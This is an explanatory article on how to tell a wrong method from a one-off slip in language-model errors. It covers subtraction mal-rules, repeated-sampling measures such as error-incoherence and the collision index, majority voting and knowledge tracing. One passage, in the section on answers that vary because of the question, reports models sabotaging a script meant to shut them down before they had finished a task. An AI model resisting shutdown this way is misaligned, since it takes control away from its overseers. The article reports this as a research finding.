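# Teaching AI models to tell a wrong method from a one-off slip in their own mistakes

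## Wrong methods and one-off slips: the distinction

A language model can fail at a problem for two reasons. In a method error, the model faithfully follows a wrong general procedure, plan or rule, and the error will recur on similar problems as long as the model uses that procedure. In an execution slip, the procedure is sound but something goes wrong in carrying it out. People who want models to learn from their failures need to know which kind occurred, because a wrong method calls for a correction that carries over to new problems, while a slip calls for a check or another try. A diagnosis states what caused the failure, which takes more than noticing that an answer is wrong or finding the line where the working went wrong.

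Column subtraction shows how little a single wrong answer settles. Suppose a solver, who could be a child or a machine, writes 52 − 27 = 35. The correct answer is 25. At least three explanations fit:

- The solver always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger. Units: 7 − 2 = 5. Tens: 5 − 2 = 3.
- The solver borrows ten for the units column but never reduces the tens digit to pay for it. Units: 12 − 7 = 5. Tens: 5 − 2 = 3.
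- The solver knows that the 5 must drop to 4 after a borrow, and forgot it this once. The written working is again 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 2 = 3.

Both faulty rules come from real pupils. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, list them among the 89 faulty subtraction procedures they had observed in schoolwork. Their example of taking the smaller digit from the larger is 81 − 38 = 57, and their example of borrowing without reducing is 62 − 44 = 28. A mal-rule is a faulty procedure that is applied consistently, so it predicts exact wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn built on earlier computer models of faulty procedures by Brown and Burton, and they credited a pupil with a mal-rule only if it reproduced the pupil's answers on an entire test.

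The two mal-rules give the same answer to 52 − 27 only because the units digits, 2 and 7, differ by 5. When the top units digit t is smaller than the bottom one b, one rule gives b − t for the units and the other gives 10 + t − b, which are equal only when b − t = 5. On 81 − 38 the rules give 57 and 53, while a solver who had only forgotten a step on 52 − 27 should get 43.

### Where the distinction comes from

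Psychologists have drawn this distinction in human errors. In *Categorization of Action Slips*, Norman (1981) examined about 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. He took the intention as given and left out errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems. Forgetting to reduce the tens digit would count as a skipped step in his scheme. The distinction is not perfectly clear even there, since he counts some misreadings of a situation as slips, such as typing text into an editor that is waiting for commands.

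James Reason's *Human Error* (1990) separates slips and lapses from mistakes by whether the actions went as planned. Slips and lapses are departures from the plan caused by a failure of execution or memory, while mistakes are actions that follow an inadequate plan. Reason gives medical examples in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a later chapter. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, but one who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake, however carefully he does the sum. Reason also counts applying a normally good rule in the wrong situation as a mistake, so the rule behind a method error may be correct in other situations.

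Reason's definition of slips, as quoted in the University of New Mexico course *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement*, includes them "regardless of whether or not the plan which guided them was adequate". One failure can therefore contain both a bad plan and a bungled step. "Execution slip" is a narrower term than Reason's because it applies only when the procedure was sound.

Linguists had drawn a similar distinction earlier, but with the terms reversed. Corder (1967), in *The Significance of Learner's Errors*, reserved "mistake" for slips of performance, caused by tiredness, strong emotion or memory lapses, and "error" for what reveals the learner's current knowledge of the language. He observed that adults usually notice their own slips at once and can correct them fairly confidently. Language teachers later turned this into a practical test, since a learner can correct a slip once someone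 points it out but cannot correct an error that comes from a gap in competence.

Changing an answer when challenged is weaker evidence of a slip than it sounds, as an exchange reprinted by Corder shows. A small child says "I showeds him" about an egg. The mother asks "You what?" and the child changes it to "I showed him". She queries that too and gets "I seed him", and only then does she supply "saw". The child revised twice in response to a bare query, yet Corder reads the exchange as a child testing hypotheses about grammar, which he treats as a matter of competence. A solver that changes its answer when challenged may likewise have slipped or may just be trying another rule.

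### How a model produces an answer

Norman tried to record what people had been thinking when they slipped. Nobody can ask a language model about this in quite the same way, and the evidence is mostly repeated runs and written records.

A model reads a text and computes a score for every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. In a process called sampling, software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature, T, controls the draw by making each token's probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the top-scoring token.

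Two runs on the same problem can therefore end differently. A fresh attempt is a new run from the start, in which the model can't see the earlier one. If the model is computing 52 − 27 and gives the tens digit "2" a probability of 0.9 and "3" a probability of 0.1, about one fresh attempt in ten will produce 35, and none will at temperature 0. If the probabilities are instead 0.4 and 0.6, every run at temperature 0 will produce 35, so the error will look systematic even though the right answer was nearly as likely.

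The other kind of evidence is the trace, the written record of a model's reasoning steps or, when the model acts as an agent in a program or game, of its actions and observations. Traces can rule out some explanations for an error. If the working for 52 − 27 contains "7 − 2 = 5", the model probably followed a rule of taking the smaller digit from the larger. If it contains "12 − 7 = 5", that rule is ruled out, but the model may have a wrong method of borrowing without reducing the tens digit, or it may have made a one-time slip.

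Actions without stated reasons are even more ambiguous. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) point out that a player who keeps pushing an object may be experimenting, carrying out a solution or acting on a wrong belief. For this reason, they had people think aloud while playing.

A trace can also leave out things that the model has computed. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, tested eight pretrained models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on problems such as 3 − 8. When the models failed, they typically gave the right number without its minus sign. The team then trained simple classifiers on the internal states of three of the models, and these could tell whether the result should be negative more than 99% of the time. Someone who read only the output might well conclude that the models had no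 concept of negative numbers, even though the information about the sign was present in their internal states.

### Where the fault lies, and whether it recurs

Corder held that slips of performance are characteristically unsystematic and errors of competence systematic. That runs two questions together. One is whether the fault lies in the method or in its execution. The other is whether the failure is a recurring error, one that comes back on fresh attempts or on similar problems, whatever its cause. The answers vary independently, as a few more versions of the subtraction case show:

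| | Comes back | Happens once, or comes and goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Method at fault** | Takes the smaller digit from the larger on every problem | Uses that rule on some problems and borrows properly on others |
| **Execution at fault** | Borrows properly, but keeps losing the reduction in long sums | Forgets the reduction once |

A wrong method that recurs is the familiar case. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck (2026)* describes something like it in a model of Meta's OPT design, trained on 100 million words of text. The paper tests the model on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. In nearly a third of 67 grammatical categories, the model consistently gave the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. A wrong rule would produce that pattern, though the probabilities alone do not prove that the model has one.

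A wrong method may also be used only some of the time. Brown and VanLehn had expected mal-rules to be as stable as bugs in a computer program, and reacted with "shock and disbelief" to signs that some pupils followed one mal-rule throughout a test and a different one a few days later. A few pupils switched in the middle of a test. They described the evidence as still informal, but it led them to say that a fault may be systematic without being stable. Language models show a related pattern on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player must work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. According to *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), weaker models working from images made most of their errors after they had found the right rule. Some went back to a rule that the feedback had shown to be wrong, which is a wrong method used part of the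 time. Others drifted off the right rule, which is harder to classify.

The same slip can recur, because habit is enough to cause it. Norman describes meaning to drive to the fish store by a route almost identical to his usual way home. Unless the intention to turn off is active at the right junction, habit takes over and he ends up "home, fishless". He could make the same slip the next time he drives to the store. Reason argues that errors are not random, and cites British railway studies of drivers running past red signals, in which a very large share of the incidents happened at relatively few signals. This suggested that the problem was badly placed signals more than bad drivers.

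*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) documents a recurring slip in which language models write a minus where a plus belongs. The researchers gave five open models several tasks, including determinants of 4×4 matrices, which the models expanded into sums of terms with alternating signs. In one case, Qwen-2.5-72B got every product and sum right but wrote one minus that should have been a plus, and answered 323 instead of 83. Across the study, wrong minuses outnumbered wrong pluses by 1,037 to 491. In Qwen, the researchers found two late layers that push towards a minus whichever sign is correct. Plain subtraction was rarely the problem, since 237 of 240 answers were right on a separate set of subtraction problems.

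Two things limit the comparison with a forgetful pupil. The models ran at temperature 0, so the error recurred across different problems, not across fresh attempts at the same one. A sceptic could also call a standing tendency towards minus signs a wrong rule in its own right, at a lower level than the written algebra. That seems partly fair, since the verdict depends on the level at which one describes the procedure. In the working the model writes down, the method was right and one step went wrong. Reminding the model of the sign rule would probably add little, since it applies the rule correctly elsewhere in the same solution.

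One-off slips cause the least trouble, largely because their effects tend to reveal them. Liu and colleagues recorded 64 people playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions whose rules the player must discover. One participant clicked just outside a button, saw nothing happen and clicked again in a better place. The participants corrected 134 of 136 such slips, but only 11 of the 15 wrong beliefs about the rules that they had accepted as true. Language models playing the same games corrected six of seven slips and 451 of 593 wrong beliefs. All these figures come from successful runs, so they probably overstate how often players recover from wrong beliefs, which could keep a player from finishing. Two of the samples are also very small, with only 15 wrong beliefs among the human players and seven slips among the models. Still, the results fit Reason's view, quoted by the Flight Safety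 Foundation, that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips and "can pass unnoticed for long periods".

### Where a correction can be kept

Once somebody has a correction, it has to go somewhere, and a language model offers three places.

The context is the text the model reads before it answers, which includes the instructions, the problem, any worked examples and its own output so far. A correction placed there works immediately and takes almost no effort, but it lasts only as long as the text stays in the context. Stored notes are text that a surrounding program saves and puts back into the context for later tasks. They let a model keep a lesson, which is a general instruction drawn from one or more attempts. However, the program has to retrieve the right note at the right time, and a bad note does harm each time it is retrieved. The weights are the numbers inside the network that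 training adjusts. A correction in the weights applies without a reminder in the context, but it can also change behaviour on problems nobody considered, and it is much harder to inspect or undo than a line of text.

The missing minus sign allows a rough comparison between changing a model's context and changing its weights. When Jobanputra and colleagues put five solved examples into the context, Llama-3-8B rose from 8% to 31% on problems with negative answers. The examples raised the share of problems where Gemma-2-9B got the size of the answer right from 25% to 96%, but it still left off the sign and scored zero. The instruction-tuned versions of the same eight models, whose weights had been trained further, scored between 88% and 100% without any examples.

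These results do not establish that changing a model's weights works better than adding context. The tuned models had room for 500 tokens of output, while the others had 20, so the tuned models could write out their working. The tuning was also not designed to fix this fault. The authors found subtraction problems with negative results in the tuning data of one model family, and they offer this only as a likely reason for the improvement.

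### Why the verdict matters

Each cause has its own remedy. A solver who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger needs a new procedure for borrowing, stored wherever it will persist, because another try at 52 − 27 will only yield 35 again. A solver who once forgot to reduce the tens digit after borrowing only needs to try again or check the answer, for example by adding 27 to it. If a slip keeps recurring at the same step, checking that step makes more sense than restating the method. A solver who occasionally uses a wrong method may already know the right one and need help choosing it.

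Mistaking a wrong method for a one-off slip wastes the retries. Worse, five runs that all end in 35 can look like confirmation, and the method remains uncorrected for the next problem.

The opposite misdiagnosis harms answers that were right before. Someone who sees 35, decides that the solver lacks a rule and writes the lesson "always reduce the tens digit by one" fixes 52 − 27 but changes the answer to 58 − 27 from 31 to 21. Children seem to acquire such rules by themselves. Brown and VanLehn describe pupils who always borrow from the leftmost digit, so that 733 − 216 becomes 427. They suggest that these pupils had practised borrowing only on two-column problems, where the leftmost digit is always the correct one to reduce. The lesson was right for every case the pupils had seen, but its scope, the set of situations in which it is meant to apply, was wrong. Which misdiagnosis does more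 harm depends on how often each kind of problem turns up, but a needless rule, unlike a needless retry, remains in effect afterwards.

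## What repeated attempts reveal about an error

The simplest test of an error is to attempt the task many times from scratch and count how often each answer appears. If thirty attempts at 52 − 27 all give 35, something stable is producing that answer. A mixture of 25, 35, 24 and 79 means that something is changing from run to run.

Statisticians describe this contrast with two quantities. Bias is the error in the average of all the attempts, and variance is how far single attempts depart from that average. In textbooks the average usually runs over many models trained on different data. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, kept one model fixed and averaged over its repeated attempts at the same task. They defined error-incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance:

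error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A model scores 0 if it makes the same error every time and 1 if its average is right, so that all its error comes from scatter.

### Three ways to get 52 − 27 wrong

Averaging 25 and 35 to get 30 would be pointless, because 30 is just another wrong answer. The calculation instead turns each answer into a row of numbers, with a 1 for the answer the solver gave and a 0 for every other candidate. The Brier score is the squared distance between that row and the row for the correct answer. A right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2, since the two rows differ by 1 in two places. If p(c) is the share of attempts that end in answer c, the average score splits into two parts:

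bias² = (1 − p(correct))² + the sum of p(c)² over the wrong answers

variance = 1 − the sum of p(c)² over all answers

Three imaginary solvers give these results:

| Solver | Answers over many fresh attempts | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Always 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Scattered | 25 on 40% of attempts, three other answers on 20% each | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| Alternating | 25 on 40% of attempts, 35 on 60% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.4 |

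For the scattered solver, bias² is 0.6² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.48 and variance is 1 − (0.4² + 3 × 0.2²) = 0.72. For the alternating solver, bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 and variance is 1 − (0.4² + 0.6²) = 0.48. Bias² and variance add up to 1.2 for each solver because both solvers are wrong on 60% of attempts.

The constant solver looks like someone following a mal-rule, and the scattered solver looks like someone making assorted slips. The alternating solver is harder to classify. Suppose it subtracts the smaller digit from the larger on 60% of attempts and borrows correctly on the rest. All its mistakes then come from one wrong method, yet 40% of its error counts as variance.

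That share can go much higher with no change in the method. If a solver is right with probability p and gives the same wrong answer whenever it errs, its variance is 2p(1 − p) and its total error is 2(1 − p), so error-incoherence, the ratio of the two, is p. If it uses the wrong rule on one attempt in ten, it scores 0.9. A score of 0 doesn't prove that the method is wrong either, because slips can also recur.

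### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters, all from 2025. The tasks included hard multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and repairs to real software by agents, scored by unit tests (SWE-bench). The researchers also asked about attitudes relevant to safety, such as how a model would respond to being switched off. They drew at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, they ran each question three times with each of ten random sets of worked examples, so the prompt varied as well as the model's random sampling.

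When the researchers sorted questions by how long the models reasoned about them, error-incoherence rose with length in every setting. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty alone could explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The longer half was more incoherent, though about equally accurate. Raising the models' reasoning budgets lowered incoherence slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so extra thinking does not seem to simply make errors random.

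*Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper*, a LessWrong post, suggests that the pattern could come from the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to more. Splitting the attempts by length would then produce the same pattern whichever model was answering. The data do not rule this out, but the correlation is useful for deciding where a retry might help, whatever its cause.

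The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. The team also trained small networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance.

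*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) hypothesizes that results vary most when a task is at the edge of an agent's ability, which suggests why size might have this effect. On much easier tasks every run succeeds, and on much harder ones every run fails in the same way. A small model might therefore miss a hard question the same way thirty times, while a larger one occasionally gets it right. The larger model's errors would then be more incoherent because it is more capable.

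Hägele and colleagues also averaged o4-mini's answers to GPQA questions in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size and bias did not change, as theory predicts. The same reasoning applies to majority voting, also known as self-consistency, in which a program takes the most common answer from several attempts. The scattered and alternating solvers are equally accurate on a single attempt. With enough attempts, voting gives the scattered solver the correct answer, 25, because that is its most common answer. But it makes the alternating solver wrong almost every time, because its most common answer is 35.

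### Disputes over the measure

Much of the published criticism concerns the word "incoherence". RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as hugely incoherent although it is hardly ever wrong. He also reads most of the experiments as showing that coherence stays the same or improves as models get larger. In the comments under the post, one member of the research team accepted that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. Another, Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for a sloppy blog post about the work but defended the paper, pointing out that incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of three settings. But those two were the imitation task and a survey of people's opinions that ranked animals, organisations and AI systems, so they provide little evidence about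 how a working language model gets questions wrong.

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, found a more serious problem in the arithmetic. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly split the cross-entropy error into bias and variance, rather than the Brier score. The cross-entropy split averages the answers with a geometric mean. When each attempt is a single letter, that mean puts nearly all its weight on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias is close to zero and the formula counts nearly all the error as variance.

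Error-incoherence is close to (1 − m)/(1 − g), where m is the share of attempts that give the most common answer and g is the share that give the correct one. The constant solver still scores 0, but the scattered solver goes from 0.6 to 1 and the alternating solver from 0.4 to 0.67. Graham and colleagues got a similar result when they ran invented data through the original code. A model that was right on eight of nine attempts scored 1.000, while one that gave the same wrong answer on eight of nine scored 0.125. The Brier version narrows the gap, giving 0.89 and 0.11. Hägele and colleagues asked the best-known models for a probability on each option instead of a single letter, so the approximation applies mainly to their results on the size of open models.

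As a result, the ratio tends to climb as a model becomes more accurate, even if its answers change less often. Graham and colleagues therefore applied four other measures to the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families on the hardest fifth of MMLU. These were the entropy of the answers (a standard measure of spread), how often two attempts disagree, how often an attempt departs from the most common answer, and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. All four fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, both on these questions and on GPQA. The last measure probably comes closest to counting slips.

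In a separate experiment that supports the same conclusion, *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reworded questions for six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models answered more consistently across the rewordings, and so did models that reasoned at length, though considerable instability remained. Together, these results make it doubtful that larger models' answers to hard questions vary more in any everyday sense. They do not challenge the finding about reasoning length, since Graham and colleagues re-measured only the effect of size.

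Answers can also vary because of the question. Graham and colleagues describe an experiment in which models often sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down before they had finished a task. They largely stopped once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority. The models had apparently interpreted an unclear instruction differently from run to run, which is neither a wrong method nor a slip. A model's answers will also vary if it has no preference between two acceptable ones. Both explanations are worth ruling out before blaming the model for inconsistency.

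### Do the wrong answers agree?

A measure that ignores the right answers avoids the trouble with accuracy. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, uses a collision index, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random from the attempts at one problem are the same. If there are n wrong answers in all and n(a) of them are the particular answer a, then

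collision index = the sum over wrong answers of n(a)(n(a) − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose the scattered and alternating solvers each make ten attempts and get six wrong. The alternating solver's six wrong answers are all 35, so its index is 1. The scattered solver gives three different wrong answers twice each, so its index is 3 × 2 × 1 / (6 × 5) = 0.2. If the alternating solver used its wrong rule less often, its error-incoherence would change but its index would stay at 1.

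Althoubi used the collision index to compare Qwen3 models answering with and without written reasoning, which the same weights can do. With eight attempts per problem, reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five benchmarks. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 in the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 in the larger. Reasoning also made the models right more often, so the remaining failures might have come from a different set of problems. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems that each mode got wrong at least twice. One of the ten cases had too few such problems, and the other nine still showed the rise. Many of the individual comparisons are noisy, so the evidence for the result is the consistent direction across them.

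*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) reports a similar pattern on questions where majority voting had failed. Wrong answers clustered more than they would have if chosen at random, and they clustered more in larger models and in those built for reasoning.

This finding and those of *The Hot Mess of AI* can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because they rest on different measures. A model that switches between the right answer and a single wrong answer has a collision index of 1 and may also have high error-incoherence. The comparisons differ too, since Althoubi switched reasoning on and off while Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. The collision index seems more useful for telling causes apart, because a standing fault of any kind should tend to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly.

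On the competition problems, voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Agreement among reasoning models' errors could make voting less effective, but reasoning also reduced the share of problems with fewer than half the attempts correct, from 37% to 14%, which left fewer votes to go wrong. Weighting the votes by signs of the models' confidence did not beat a plain majority in any of 280 combinations of method, model and dataset. Checks that look for disagreement can miss shared errors altogether. Althoubi cites 2025 work by Tan and colleagues in which such a detector did worse than chance on errors that all fifteen samples shared.

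Counting final answers can also miss a repeated error, because two attempts might set up the same wrong equation and then end in different numbers after a later slip. *Where Larger Models Excel* (2026) avoids this problem by locating the first error in each attempt and assigning it to one of five stages, from reading the text through to later steps such as calculation. Its Error Dispersion Index is 0 when all the first errors fall at one stage and approaches 1 when they spread evenly across the stages. The index relies on a person or model finding the first error correctly, and errors at the same stage may have different causes.

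### Failures tied to particular inputs

Rerunning the same problem and trying similar ones can give opposite impressions of the same fault. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, using school mathematics problems that models have nearly mastered. They turned problems into templates, made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers, and tested three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

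The failures clustered on particular values. On a template about coffee, 86% of Qwen's failures came when the recipe's ratio of sugar to water ended in 1. On one about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. On a third template, 81% of Gemini's failures came when an area was 35.

The written working suggests that these clusters have different causes. The coffee problem gives a ratio of 15 teaspoons of sugar to 1 cup of water and a combined count of 736, so the answer is 736 × 15/16 = 690. Qwen repeatedly converted the cup into 16 teaspoons, which the problem doesn't call for. That looks like a wrong method triggered by a particular number. In the juggling problem, gpt-oss correctly reached 84 × 2/7 but then wrote 12 instead of 24. Gemini went wrong on 35 × 43. Both are recurring execution slips, because the model had a sound plan but kept getting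 the same calculation wrong.

Someone who reran the juggling problem with other fractions would rarely see the error again and might dismiss it as a fluke. Rerunning the problem unchanged would show that the error recurs often and isn't a fluke. A useful test therefore needs to repeat a problem both with and without changes.

The study's design favours recurring failures. Kim and colleagues counted a failure only when a majority vote over several attempts was wrong, which removes most one-off slips. The clustering became sharper as they added attempts to the vote. Their finding therefore describes the errors that remain after voting on nearly solved tasks, while Hägele and colleagues looked at all errors on harder tasks. The two results are reasonably consistent, but neither shows how common wrong methods are relative to slips across tasks in general.

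A model can also repeat an error because of how a question is presented, and changing the presentation can expose this. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), several people independently ran the same tests. On 28% of the GPQA cases for OpenAI's gpt-4.1, all of them got a confident wrong answer, meaning one on which the model's attempts agreed. Some of that agreement depended on the option's position in the list. When the experimenters shuffled the options, the accuracy of the smaller gpt-4.1-mini fell from 50% to 29%, and its most common answer kept the same content in only 35% of cases. The drop in accuracy is uncertain because there were only 48 questions. Still, a model that keeps choosing option C may be favoring the letter rather than holding a wrong belief about the science.

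### Matching the pattern to a remedy

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) sorts repeated runs of tool-using agents by outcome. On tasks where an agent always failed, it tended to take the same wrong path, which the paper treats as a lack of ability. On tasks where it sometimes succeeded, its paths varied most, and the paper attributes the failures to random drift away from a strategy the agent could follow. That second explanation can be wrong, because the alternating solver also gets mixed results, but from a wrong method.

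Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, go further and attach a remedy to each pattern. Their survey of the field includes a table of eight failure signatures, five of which appear here in simplified wording:

| What one sees | Likely source | Suggested remedy | Likely to be wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong formulation in every attempt | Systematic error in setting up the problem | Reformulate or replan | Majority voting |
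| The same arithmetic or factual slip in every attempt | Systematic error in computation | Executable check, such as running the sum as code | Longer reasoning |
| Answers vary, but the correct one keeps appearing | Variance | Majority voting or reranking | One longer chain of reasoning |
| An early commitment closes off other paths | Search that narrowed too soon | Branch and keep alternatives open | Checking a single path |
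| Facts or dependencies get lost | Poor record of the current state | An explicit, structured record | More agents or longer traces |

The first two rows matter most for telling a method error from a slip. Both describe recurring errors that would look like bias in the Brier calculation, but one calls for a new plan and the other for a calculator. If an error recurs, voting will probably fail, but the user has to check the working to choose between the two remedies.

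Cai and colleagues call the table a diagnostic hypothesis and warn that the same signature can have different causes. Published results are consistent with parts of the table. Majority voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems, but only from 79.0% to 80.7% on common-sense questions. On problems with large numbers, OpenAI's Codex scored 23.1% when it reasoned in words and 61.2% when it wrote programs to do the arithmetic. Neither comparison sorted the failures by signature and then tested matched and mismatched remedies with equal resources. Cai and colleagues propose that experiment and say it would count against their scheme if the matched remedies did no better.

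*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, a LessWrong post, also divides up the variance row. It suggests that an agent may lose track of information it had, fail to look for information it needed, or weigh everything correctly and still choose badly. The post proposes restoring the lost information just before the decision to see whether the behaviour changes, which is similar to replaying a run from the middle. It reports no results, but it rightly notes that a single figure for variance cannot separate these causes.

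### How much one repetition is worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to reason about a handful of attempts. As an invented example, suppose that before any retry, a failure has a 0.3 chance of being a method error and a 0.7 chance of being a slip. Suppose also that a fresh attempt repeats the wrong answer with probability 0.9 after a method error and 0.05 after a slip.

If the error comes back, the probability of a method error becomes

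0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.27 / 0.305 = 0.885

If it does not come back, the probability becomes

0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.03 / 0.695 = 0.043

One retry thus looks nearly decisive in either direction, but only assuming that slips seldom recur and wrong methods nearly always do. If slips recurred half the time, a repeated error would raise the probability of a wrong method only to 0.44. If a solver with a wrong method used it on just 60% of attempts, that probability would still be 0.15 after one clean retry.

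More retries cannot make up for leaving out a possible explanation of an error. Suppose the 0.7 probability of a slip consists of 0.6 for one-off slips and 0.1 for slips that recur as reliably as a wrong method. One recurrence then raises the probability of a method error to 0.69. Further recurrences bring it closer to 0.75 but never above, because a wrong method and a recurring slip are equally likely to repeat the error. Telling them apart requires a test on which they would produce different results.

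Designers of teaching software worked out a similar calculation decades ago. In *Knowledge tracing*, Corbett and Anderson (1994) used a student's series of right and wrong answers to estimate whether the student had learned a skill. The method's four parameters, as listed in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, are the chance that the student knows the skill at the start, the chance of learning it at each step, and the chances of a slip and a guess. A slip is a wrong answer from a student who knows the skill, and a guess is a right answer from one who does not.

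If the student has a 0.7 chance of knowing the skill, the slip parameter is 0.05 and the guess parameter is 0.1, then after one wrong answer the probability is 0.885 that the student lacks the skill and 0.115 that the answer was a slip. This is the same calculation as before. A language model with fixed weights and no stored notes learns nothing between fresh attempts, so the learning parameter can be omitted. The analogy is inexact because a student who lacks a skill may have no method at all, while a method error involves a specific wrong method.

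The problem with the alternating solver also arises in knowledge tracing. Baker, Corbett and Aleven (2008), in *More Accurate Student Modeling Through Contextual Estimation of Slip and Guess Probabilities*, describe a result by Joseph Beck that different parameter values can fit the same answers equally well. If a solver is right 40% of the time, we can't tell from the answers alone whether it knows the skill and slips on 60% of attempts, or lacks the skill and guesses right on 40%.

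One response is to limit the parameters. According to the course page *KT Learning Lab 1*, Corbett and Anderson kept the probability of a guess below 0.3 and of a slip below 0.1, partly because they thought higher values implausible. Baker and colleagues proposed keeping each below 0.5, since above that level an answer no longer means what it appears to mean. Under the looser limits, the solver that is right 40% of the time must be guessing, while the stricter limits rule out both guessing and slipping as explanations. Such limits may suit pupils, but a language model can know a rule and still break it regularly, as the missing minus signs showed.

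Baker and colleagues also took a more promising approach, estimating the chance of a slip for each answer from its context instead of using one value for the whole skill. For a language model, that context includes the trace, where a bad plan and a badly executed step should appear in different places.

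## Separating a bad plan from bad execution

The same wrong line in a trace can come from a bad plan or from a slip in following a good one. To try to rule out a bad plan, experimenters give the model a correct plan and all the facts it needs, then see whether it can carry the plan out. Any remaining failures are failures of execution, as long as the model interpreted the plan correctly and did not disregard it.

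### A task with nothing to plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separate planning, which is deciding which steps to take and in what order, from execution, which is carrying those steps out. The prompt in their task contains a dictionary that gives each of a set of common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the experimenters name a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Because the word serves as the plan for that turn and the dictionary supplies the knowledge, the model only has to execute the steps.

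Suppose the dictionary lists "grape" as 31, "chair" as −12 and "river" as 45. The correct running totals are 31, 19 and 64. A model that reports 31, 29 and 74 has made one mistake, on "chair". Its last step is right, because 29 + 45 = 74. Sinha and colleagues score each turn by whether the total changed by the right amount, so an earlier mistake doesn't count again. They also record how often a model completes a run of a given length with no mistakes.

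They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion, and told the models to answer without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no mistakes.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps right in a row with probability pⁿ. The run length at which its chance of success falls to 50% is ln(0.5)/ln(p), rounded up. A few values show how sensitive long tasks are to small differences in p:

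| Accuracy per step | Chance of 15 flawless steps | Chance of 100 flawless steps | Length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 86% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would barely change its score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. The "illusion" in the paper's title refers to how progress can look slow on short tests while the length of task that a model can finish grows quickly.

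A model with a perfect method and 99% accuracy per step will fail 63% of its 100-step tasks, so failure on a long task is weak evidence of a wrong method. It helps to compare where several fresh attempts first go wrong. If slips are equally likely at every step, the first errors will be scattered along the run, while a wrong rule should cause trouble wherever it applies.

However, Sinha and colleagues plotted Qwen3-32B's accuracy turn by turn and found that it fell as the run went on. Constant accuracy does not fit the model's results, because a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 would imply about 95.5% accuracy per turn, well below its almost perfect accuracy on the first turn.

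### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Models might get worse because the conversation grows longer, or because it contains more of their own errors. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

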